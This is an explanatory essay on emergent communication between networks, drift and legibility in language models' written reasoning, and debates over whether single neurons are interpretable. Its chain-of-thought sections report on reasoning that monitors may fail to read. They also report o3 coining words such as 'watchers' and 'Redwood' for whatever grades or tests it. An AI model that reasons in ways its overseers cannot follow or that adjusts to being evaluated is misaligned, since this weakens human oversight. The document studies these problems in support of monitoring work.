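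In both experiments in the study by Chlapanis and colleagues, the answers that models from different companies gave about abstract nouns correlated substantially more with one another than with the human answers. The models may agree because they share an experience, consisting mostly of text, that differs from the one people share. This is a simpler explanation than that the models found the natural way to describe justice or adventure, which someone who compared only the models might conclude.

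## What symbols do machines invent when they must communicate?

Researchers in emergent communication try to remove the influence of human data on the symbols that networks form. They train two networks on a task that the networks can solve only by exchanging signals, and the signals acquire their meanings during training.

### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic set-up in 1969 to explain how a signal can acquire meaning by convention. A sender sees which state the world is in and sends a message. A receiver sees only the message and chooses an act. If the act fits the state, both players get a reward.

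The smallest signaling game in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) has two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. The players choose by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked m₀ and m₁, and the receiver has an urn for each message, with balls marked a₀ and a₁. In a common learning rule, after a success each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. The first draws succeed about half the time by chance, and every success makes the same combination more likely. Play can settle on m₀ for one state and m₁ for the other, or on the reverse. Both codes work perfectly, so early luck decides which one the players adopt. The marks have no meaning apart from how the players use them.

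In the neural version, the sender is a network that receives an item, such as a photograph, and produces one or more tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. The receiver is a second network that must pick out or reconstruct the item. Training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded choices more likely.

### Codes without parts

People who have never seen a green dotted square can still understand the phrase, because they know its words from other phrases. This property of language is called compositionality. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested whether two networks would develop a language with this property. Their world had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One network, A-BOT, saw an object. The other, Q-BOT, did not see it but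 had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, Q-BOT sent a single token and A-BOT replied with one. Q-BOT then guessed the two attributes.

Kottur and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which were new combinations of familiar attributes. They tried three versions of the game, and the networks got every training case right in all of them, but with very different codes.

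When each network had 64 tokens, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of tokens as code numbers for whole objects. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both stood for a filled red triangle. A code like this has no entry for a new object, and Q-BOT got both attributes right in only 25.6% of the test cases.

The researchers then allowed Q-BOT three tokens and A-BOT twelve, exactly enough for one token per attribute and one per value, but the networks didn't use them that way. Q-BOT conveyed the whole task with its first token, and A-BOT identified one of the sixteen possible answers with a combination of two tokens, neither of which had a fixed meaning of its own. The networks scored 38.5% on new objects.

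Finally, they cut A-BOT to four tokens and erased its memory between rounds. A-BOT could no longer tell which round it was in, so its answer to a given question had to mean the same thing in both. Q-BOT learned to use its three tokens to ask for colour, shape and style, and A-BOT's token 1 meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after one about shape. A person with a short table of these meanings could predict the exchange for any object. The score on new objects rose to 74.4%. The test set had only about thirteen objects, but the differences in score are large.

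The readable code appeared only after the researchers had blocked the alternatives one by one. Hinton had done something similar when he put narrow layers into the family-tree network by hand.

### Success on noise

Kottur's objects were lists of attributes. Photographs leave a network more room to use properties that people would not choose. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) repeated a 2017 game in which the sender and the receiver see the same two photographs, each of a different kind of thing. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 tokens. The photographs covered 463 categories, such as beavers and bayonets, and the players received them as lists of numbers from a network already trained to recognise objects.

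To see what the players had learned, Bouchacourt and Baroni compared how similar pairs of images were in the input, for the sender and for the receiver. The sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98, but each correlated at only 0.33 with those in the input. Two avocados with a similarity of 0.82 in the input had a similarity of −0.27 for the sender. A cabin in a field and a telephone, which had almost nothing in common in the input, had a similarity of 0.94 for the sender.

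The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. The players still picked the right item 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers switched which item in a noise pair was the target, the sender's preferred token changed in more than 99% of pairs. This suggests that the tokens express a comparison, something like "the one with more of this property", rather than naming a kind of object.

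Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the networks extracted no concept-level information at all, which is slightly stronger than the noise test supports. In a harder version of the game, the receiver saw a different picture of the same kind of thing, such as another beaver. Only 19 of 100 training runs worked, but the best pair succeeded 83% of the time. Its tokens must have tracked something that pictures of the same kind of thing tend to share, even if it was only colour or texture. That pair also scored 87% on noise, so what it tracked did not depend on the picture containing an object.

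*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such codes to hash codes, short strings that a program calculates from raw data without regard to what the data depict. In its experiments, the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, so the message has to carry more information than it would if there were only two.

### Long words for common things

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that frequent words tend to be short, and this holds in every human language that researchers have studied. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether it also holds for a code that two networks invent. One network, the sender, received one of 1,000 abstract items, and the other, the receiver, had to identify it from the sender's string of up to 30 symbols. Some items were far more common than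 others, as in a real vocabulary. The most common item came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often.

With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, close to the maximum, compared with 3.7 for English words and 2.3 for the most efficient possible code. The most common items got the longest messages, the opposite of what Zipf found in human languages.

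Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the receiver by studying networks before training. An untrained sender has no preference for long messages. But an untrained receiver's activation vectors are further apart for the long messages of the trained networks than for English words or the efficient code, which makes those messages easier to tell apart. A human speaker has a reason to be brief, because speaking takes effort, but the sender had none. The researchers supplied one by adding a term to the error that training minimises:

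new error = old error + α × (length of message)

With α = 0.5, the average length fell to 7.2 symbols and the most common items got the shortest messages. With a much larger α, the networks failed to learn to communicate.

The strange code therefore depended on the networks being able to send long messages without extra effort. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an artificial-language experiment in which people also preferred longer words when these took no extra effort. It is unclear how general the result is, because both players were LSTM networks and the receiver's preference for long strings may be specific to that type of network.

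### Translation by matched beliefs

These experiments reveal a good deal about the codes, but not what any particular message means. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to translate messages directly. Their networks exchanged lists of 64 numbers instead of tokens, a language the researchers called "neuralese". In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross a map without colliding.

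A translator between two human languages can learn from texts that exist in both, but nobody had written anything in both neuralese and English. Recording what people and networks say in the same situation isn't enough either. One might announce its position while the other announces that it is entering the junction. Andreas and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of a message by the belief it produces. If the speaker is in state x_a and the listener observes x_b, the belief after a message z is a probability for each state the speaker might be in:

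β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

A phrase z′ is a good translation of z if it produces nearly the same belief in the situations where z is likely to occur:

q(z, z′) = average of D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q.

Choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly can produce false translations. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, a listener pulls the right lever for a hexagon only if told that it has few sides. They instead wanted people to form true beliefs about what a network was conveying, and they proved that, in a simplified game, translating this way limits the loss of reward. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and q is at most D, a rational listener who relies on the translation gets on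 average at most √(2D) less than one who shares the speaker's language.

The phrases for the driving game came from about 400 games between people. To test the translations, a listener guessed which of two states the speaker had been in. The listener was right 57% of the time when neuralese was translated into English, and 61% in the other direction. Choosing a phrase at random gave 50%, and choosing the phrase people used most often in the same situations gave 45%. Two networks sharing neuralese reached 85%, so translation lost much of the content. The method did better in a simpler game about colours, where a listener relying on translated neuralese was slightly more accurate than one listening to human descriptions. The human listener in these tests was simulated, and its choices matched those of real people in 77% to 83% of cases.

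The method chooses from a list of things people said in the game, so it always returns some phrase, however poor. A high q for even the best phrase would be a sign that the list contains no adequate translation. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the same criterion could apply to any network in which one part encodes an input for another part to decode, which anticipates later attempts to translate a single network's activations into text.

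### Populations and language models

In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), the sender and receiver are in separate environments and share almost nothing except the signal and the reward. They can learn to coordinate without interpreting the signals in the same way. The two networks in Bouchacourt and Baroni's game agreed with each other, but this result indicates that networks can succeed without such agreement.

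Other researchers have replaced the fixed pair with a population. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), each round draws a new speaker and listener from a group of agents and puts them in a shared scene, where the speaker has to refer to one object. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) also uses a population, made up of simulated agents modelled on honeybees. An agent that meets many partners can't rely on a code that only one of them understands. This is closer to the conditions in which human languages developed.

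A third group of studies uses language models as players. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two models play 200 rounds in which the receiver chooses among four candidates, and the researchers vary what the players can remember. Some versions give each player private notes, and one adds a public table of the signals that have worked. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has models that handle images and text develop a language for a task, and measures how hard that language is for an outsider to interpret. Because these players already know English, the studies are a poor test of what machines would invent from nothing, but a better guide to whether systems people use could develop codes their users can't follow.

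### When written reasoning drifts from English

A language model can develop unusual language without a partner. Modern models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Developers improve this reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. The chain of thought then resembles a message in a signalling game that the model sends to itself. It starts out in English because the model learned from human text, but a reward based only on the final answer does nothing to keep it in English.

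Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, made this argument precise. They define a model's drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, over prompts x, between the reasoning and answers that people would write, P, and those the model π writes:

drift(π) = average over x of D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

They prove that training on verifiable rewards sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of example texts does. They also prove that loosening any limit on drift raises the best possible reward. They therefore conclude that developers of the most advanced models may be unable to make reasoning easier to monitor without making the models worse.

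The theorems don't quite support that conclusion, because this definition counts anything people would be unlikely to write as drift. If people usually get a certain kind of problem wrong, a model that solves it in clear English has, by this definition, drifted far from them, even though they can read every word. Sullivan and Koller point out that if a model kept people's mistaken reasoning but attached correct answers to it, it would have changed what the reasoning means. That is true, but the model could instead write better reasoning. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how much drift practical training requires.

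In their experiments, actual drift was greater under reinforcement learning than under imitation when the task was new, meaning that the starting model could not already produce the required reasoning. Training runs that started from the same model and used the same data drifted in different ways. In one example, a small model wrote about the cost of a dog when it was calculating the cost of grooming it.

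### Scoring legibility

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale for whether the person who asked a question could follow a language model's written reasoning, even if it is confused or wrong. The scale runs from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the prompt) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Another language model assigns the scores, and only for hard problems that the first model solved, since easy ones might not need written reasoning. When the researchers tested this grader by damaging good reasoning, for example by encoding it or swapping in random words, the scores fell from near 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%.

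They then scored five models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on difficult tests. Average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and no piece of reasoning scored below 2. The most common faults were repetition and convoluted structure, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally used Chinese. The results cover 2025 models on benchmark questions, and the researchers warn that the grader could miss kinds of illegibility they hadn't thought of.

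*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all report on legibility, but define and measure it differently, so readers can't directly compare their figures. Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and measures how well the weaker model can continue it. The study notes that this matters for safety because developers may come to rely on weaker, cheaper models as monitors.

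The clearest failures come from OpenAI's models. The reasoning of o3, released in 2025, includes strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A discussion under the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* cites a count in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. It also quotes OpenAI's report that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

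### New meanings or leftover noise

Training may give old words new meanings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, compared versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever outside the task's scenario might be checking or grading the model. GPT-5, a later model, seems to use "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. Each of these words looks normal in its sentence, so finding them took extensive manual reading, and legibility scores could easily miss them.

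Another explanation is that the odd passages are leftovers with no function. If the reward ignores a meaningless phrase, nothing in training pushes the model to drop it. In the discussion of o3, Schoen argues that the endless repetitions came almost entirely from later safety training, while reinforcement learning to improve ability produced the shifts in meaning. So the two explanations could be right about different passages from the same model.

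*The unintelligibility is ours* gives a third explanation, that some apparent new language is copied from human notes. In long puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg", even though it processes "Dog" as one token and "Dg" as two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when written in whole words. Some of the model's Chinese also contains a wrong character that is pronounced the same as the right one, a common slip for people typing on a phonetic keyboard, which the model doesn't use.

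Some illegible reasoning comes from a faulty set-up for running the model, not from training. A 2025 paper by Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1 often lapsed into gibberish on hard science questions, with an average illegibility score of 4.3. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same code with the model hosted by a different company. The average fell to about 2.3, and no answer scored above 5. The share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the first server had produced the worst gibberish. Jose accepted that a faulty set-up had contaminated his results, though he noted that illegible reasoning could still be better than none.

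Jose had also found that removing the illegible parts made models considerably less accurate, which Sullivan and Koller take as evidence that the text was useful. But *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* includes the objection that deletion leaves the model with a text unlike any it would normally produce, which alone might hurt its performance. A fairer test would replace the odd passage with plain English of the same apparent meaning. If accuracy holds up, either the model didn't need the passage or English could replace it. A second test, using an equally long passage of irrelevant English, could distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy falls only with the irrelevant English, the passage was useful, but English could replace it. If accuracy falls in both tests, either the translation is wrong or the passage does something English doesn't capture.

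The matched-belief criterion could help choose the replacement. For "watchers", a researcher could record how likely the model is to write each possible continuation after the word, and then substitute "the people grading this" or "the characters in the story". A phrase that leaves those probabilities almost unchanged in many contexts is a good translation. Deleting a leftover word or replacing it with filler should also leave the probabilities about the same.

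## Does one hidden unit stand for one thing?

A person can begin by reading a model's written reasoning, but a hidden unit gives only a number. Modern networks also have far too many units for anyone to inspect them as Hinton inspected the family-tree network. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by today's standards, has 307,200. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker ways to give a unit a label, a human description of what it responds to.

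A short label fits a hidden unit only if the unit responds to one kind of thing. Researchers call such a unit monosemantic, and they call a unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. For some years, much of the field thought polysemantic units were normal in large networks. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped establish this view argued that it was mistaken.

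### Finding what excites a unit

The simplest way to find out what a hidden unit responds to is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. If the top fifty photographs all show dogs, "dogs" is the obvious label, but many of them will also show grass, leads or owners, and you can't tell from the activations alone whether the unit responds to the dogs or to one of these.

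Another method makes an input specially. The calculation that back-propagation uses to correct weights can also find how a unit's activation would change if each pixel of a picture became slightly brighter. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a program that starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation a:

pixel ← pixel + step × ∂a/∂pixel

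After many steps the noise may turn into something like fur or the spokes of a wheel. The picture contains little that doesn't excite the unit, so it can show what the unit responds to more clearly than a photograph. Without constraints, though, the method tends to produce fine patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't resemble anything recognisable. Researchers add rules that favour smoother images, which make the result easier to recognise but may make it look more like a familiar object than it should.

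Both methods leave the naming to whoever looks at the pictures. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, does the naming with a fixed list of about 1,200 concepts, such as "dog", "wheel" and "striped". People had already marked which pixels show each concept in a collection of over 60,000 images. An image network applies each unit at every position in a picture, so the unit's activations form a coarse map of the picture. The program enlarges this map to the picture's size and keeps the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It then measures how far these regions, M, overlap with the pixels marked for a concept, L. The score is the intersection over union:

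IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

Suppose that M covers 1,000 pixels, the dogs cover 3,000, and 600 pixels are in both. The score is 600 / 3,400, or about 0.18. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is so low that a unit could be labelled "dog" even though nine tenths of the area that excites it shows something else. If M covers 1,000 pixels, the dogs cover 1,500, and 100 pixels are in both, the score is still just over 0.04.

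Bau and colleagues also compared the individual units in a layer with random mixtures of those units that together preserve the layer's information. Far fewer of the mixtures matched a concept, so training had aligned at least some human concepts with individual units in these networks.

Like early comparisons of hidden units with known categories, Network Dissection can find only concepts that someone thought of in advance. A unit that sorts pictures in a way that isn't on the list will get either no label or the label of a listed concept it happens to overlap with.

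### When a language model writes the label

In 2023 a group at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata did without the fixed list by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They first ran a large body of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). They then gave GPT-4 a few of the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activations marked, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron.

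The next step was to check the label. GPT-4 received other passages together with the label but without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a, over all the tokens:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

A bar over a letter marks the average. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.7 means about half.

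This test is useful because it applies the label to text the labeller hadn't seen, so a label that sounds convincing can still fail. Most labels failed, and only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored above 0.7.

However, a low score can have more than one cause. GPT-4 may have written a bad label or applied a good one badly, or the neuron may have no short description. For neurons with several roles, *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the passages that excite the neuron, describes each group, and revises the descriptions after comparing them with the real activations. On three open language models, these multi-part descriptions scored higher than labels written in a single pass. Some neurons with poor scores may therefore have had two or three describable roles that didn't fit in a single phrase.

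### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The 1.7% figure came from tests that mixed high-activation passages with random ones. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% of the neurons scored above 0.7. Labels written from the strongest examples often fitted other strong examples but gave GPT-4 little information about what the neuron did the rest of the time.

A neuron might reach 10 on "Paris" and 3 on the names of other French towns. The twenty passages that activate it most would all mention Paris, so "Paris" would look like a perfect label. But if the text mentions other French towns more often than Paris, the label misses most of the neuron's activations. A dataset that mentions no French town except Paris would never reveal the error. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the finding that a neuron's explanation can change with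 the dataset among the field's older reasons for distrusting neurons.

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly also show only what excites it, not its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It pushes the model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron has the same easily described effect on the output in both cases, although its inputs mix hacking software with the Bible.

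### The unit for cat faces and car fronts

The best-known example of a polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Researchers call it 4e:55, after its layer and its number within the layer. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented 4e:55 in *Zoom In* as a clear example of a unit that mixes unrelated concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the unit in *Towards Monosemanticity* to argue against reading networks one neuron at a time, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* brought it to a wide audience. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so unrelated things would share a unit merely because they rarely occur together. It is now disputed whether this happens in neurons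 at all, and Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that it mostly doesn't.

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, withdrew his earlier reading in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his account of changing his mind. He opened the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show, then saw that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

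The shape label also fits other images that activate the unit. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* mentions V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and reports that rounded shapes push the activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are the most telling because "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table, while "cats and cars" does not.

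The images are also few, and someone picked them out after forming the hypothesis. In a stricter test, like the one for language models, one person would know only the phrase "V shape" and another only "cats and cars." Each would predict the unit's activation on thousands of ordinary photographs, including round-faced cats, cars seen from the side, and road signs.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape. The shape alone may drive the unit, in which case the 2020 label was wrong. Or the unit may respond to cats and cars in particular, and the shape explains why one unit responds to both. In the second case a person still needs both words to predict what the unit does, so it is still polysemantic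 in the ordinary sense, but the mixture isn't arbitrary.

Cammarata also reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units that detect a pose, such as a head or vehicle turned a certain way, across cars, dogs and other objects. He thinks nobody had noticed them before, probably because people describe pictures by naming the things in them. When he is stuck on a unit, he asks himself how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

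### Recursive generalization

Cammarata offers a more general explanation for units that look polysemantic, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires related uses, and these acquire related uses of their own. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last uses would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

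Training could plausibly produce this. A neuron that fires on "diy" can help the model predict the words that tend to follow, such as those about tools or home repair. Similar words follow "do it yourself", so a small change to the neuron's incoming weights lets it help there too. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, and extending a neuron that already has nearly the right effect may take less change than starting a new one.

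Superposition also predicts neurons with several uses, but those uses should be unrelated, whereas growth by generalization should leave a path from each use to the next. Cammarata looked for such paths by retraining InceptionV1 in its original design and following the units he found hardest to interpret during training. He reports that they came to respond to things related to what they already responded to.

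In a language model he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and some web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and a translation of the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr".

This is good evidence that a strange list of examples can have a simple explanation, but a determined reader can find something in common among nearly any set of things. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles. The intended explanation is that Italy produces all of them. A reader could equally suggest that they all appear in magazine advertisements, and the list alone wouldn't show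 which description is right, or whether either is.

The label "V shape" lets people predict new cases, whereas someone told only that a neuron "detects iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself". The history of the "iy" neuron explains why its uses belong together, but a person still has to learn each use separately to know what the neuron's activation means in a particular sentence.

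Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects on similar grounds. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that a neuron with two or three uses is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the uses are similar from the network's point of view. He adds that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who hasn't yet found a good explanation.

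He and Nanda could agree about every input that activates the "do it yourself" neuron and still disagree about whether it does one thing or three. The answer depends on the vocabulary used to describe the neuron, as it does with Hinton's local and distributed codes. Cammarata now thinks monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question", and that it is better to ask what a neuron passes to the rest of the network and what it blocks.

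### Counting neurons with one job

The essay's most widely reported figures concern Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count poles instead of neurons, and this requires some explanation. In GPT-2 XL a neuron's activation is positive or close to zero. In Qwen3-32B it can also be strongly negative, because the neuron computes two totals from the activation vector x that reaches it, using two sets of weights, g and u, and multiplies them:

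a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and almost zero when the input is large and negative. The first total therefore works like a gate. When the gate is closed, the activation is close to zero, and when it is open, the second total determines whether the activation is positive or negative. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed list of numbers, w, to the vector that later layers use. A negative activation adds w with its signs reversed, so it has the opposite effect. The neuron's two poles are the positive and negative ends of its activation range.

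In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, which can be compared with the 1.7% from 2023.

| Share | What the researchers counted | What a neuron had to do to count |
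|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL neurons, 2023 | Have a label from which GPT-4 could predict its activations, with a correlation above 0.7 |
| About 70% | 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, 2026 | Have one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B poles, 2026 | Have one main job, with small related offshoots allowed |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi notes. The 2023 test measured how well a neuron's label predicted when it fired. A neuron that fires only on trains, but only on some mentions of them for reasons its label doesn't capture, would have failed that test despite having one main meaning. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the figure. A neuron that detects legal terms at one end and recipes at the other counts as two poles with one job each, but as a whole neuron it would count as mixed.

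GPT-2 XL, at least, is the same network in both years. With a random sample of 500 neurons, chance would move a figure of 70% by only about four points either way, so most of the difference must come from the new criterion, the better tools, or both. Running the 2023 correlation test on those 500 neurons with the new labels would show how much each contributed.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down into the weak activations he looks. For example, he describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In cases that seemed unrelated, he found that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. His tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. He says he doesn't think a single score is important, and gave one because early readers of the essay felt lost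 without it.

### Testing the new labels

Chris Potts, of Stanford University, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). The criticism was fair when he made it in October, since the essay relied largely on examples and preliminary audits. Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November.

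Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. To test how much weak activations matter, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen sub-networks to zero for each token. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes when it is strongly active.

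They then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar causes and effects into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This answers part of Nanda's objection, because the grouping depends on connections inside the network and not on whether a reader can think of a phrase that covers all the examples. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

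AI agents next ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the researchers tested in several ways. A model that had only the description could tell passages that excite the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the vaguer description "places in the western United States" would do nearly as well, because random text seldom mentions either.

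Simulation is a harder test of a description. The researchers switched the neuron off, which increased the model's error, and then substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. A wrong or vague description would put activations in the wrong places and undo much less.

In the last test, a model used the description to write text that would excite the neuron. These texts excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The test does for text what *Feature Visualization* did for images, except that the program works from the label. Success therefore shows that the label captures something the neuron responds to. It can't show that the label is complete, because a text full of mentions of Paris would excite the neuron in the Paris example very strongly.

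These results all depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that this research is largely meant to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and on puzzles whose patterns it has to learn on the spot. The 2.9% is also an average, so weak activations that hardly matter in ordinary text could matter a great deal in a rare kind of text without changing the figure much.

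Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found support for interpreting single neurons by looking at the words and concepts that a neuron's output favours. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. But the result is useful for anyone who wants to know what a neuron is doing in a particular sentence, where its other uses may not come up.

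### Larger networks and narrower neurons

Cammarata argues that individual neurons are easier to read in larger networks, because each neuron can represent a narrower concept when there are more of them.

His clearest evidence comes from image networks. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training pictures the same but adopted improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that they were easy to interpret at every size. One unit in a small version might cover many kinds of car, while separate units in a larger version cover particular kinds. This is a fairly direct test of whether a shortage of units forces networks to mix unrelated things, because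 if it did, the small versions should have been full of mixtures.

The evidence for language models is more limited. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. GPT-2 XL has a lower share of neurons with one meaning than Qwen3-32B, which fits the claim. But the two models also differ in design and training, and he counted neurons in one and poles in the other.

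A narrower concept may be easier to recognise and still have no single word for it. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he and his colleagues have found. No English word covers this feeling, but it counts as named in the sense that existing words can describe it. Larger networks may therefore need longer labels, and a fixed list like the one in Network Dissection would miss many of these concepts.

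A larger model can also use more neurons per token, which leaves more to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the Goodfire test on 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to find how many neurons each one needs per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. The study didn't measure how easy the neurons were to label. It indicates that even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone explaining one step of the largest model's work would have about twenty times as many labels to consider as in the smallest.

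### Neurons in combination

Knowing what each of those neurons responds to wouldn't explain how they work together. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and he thinks the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of where the field stands. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can label a neuron without understanding what the network does with it.

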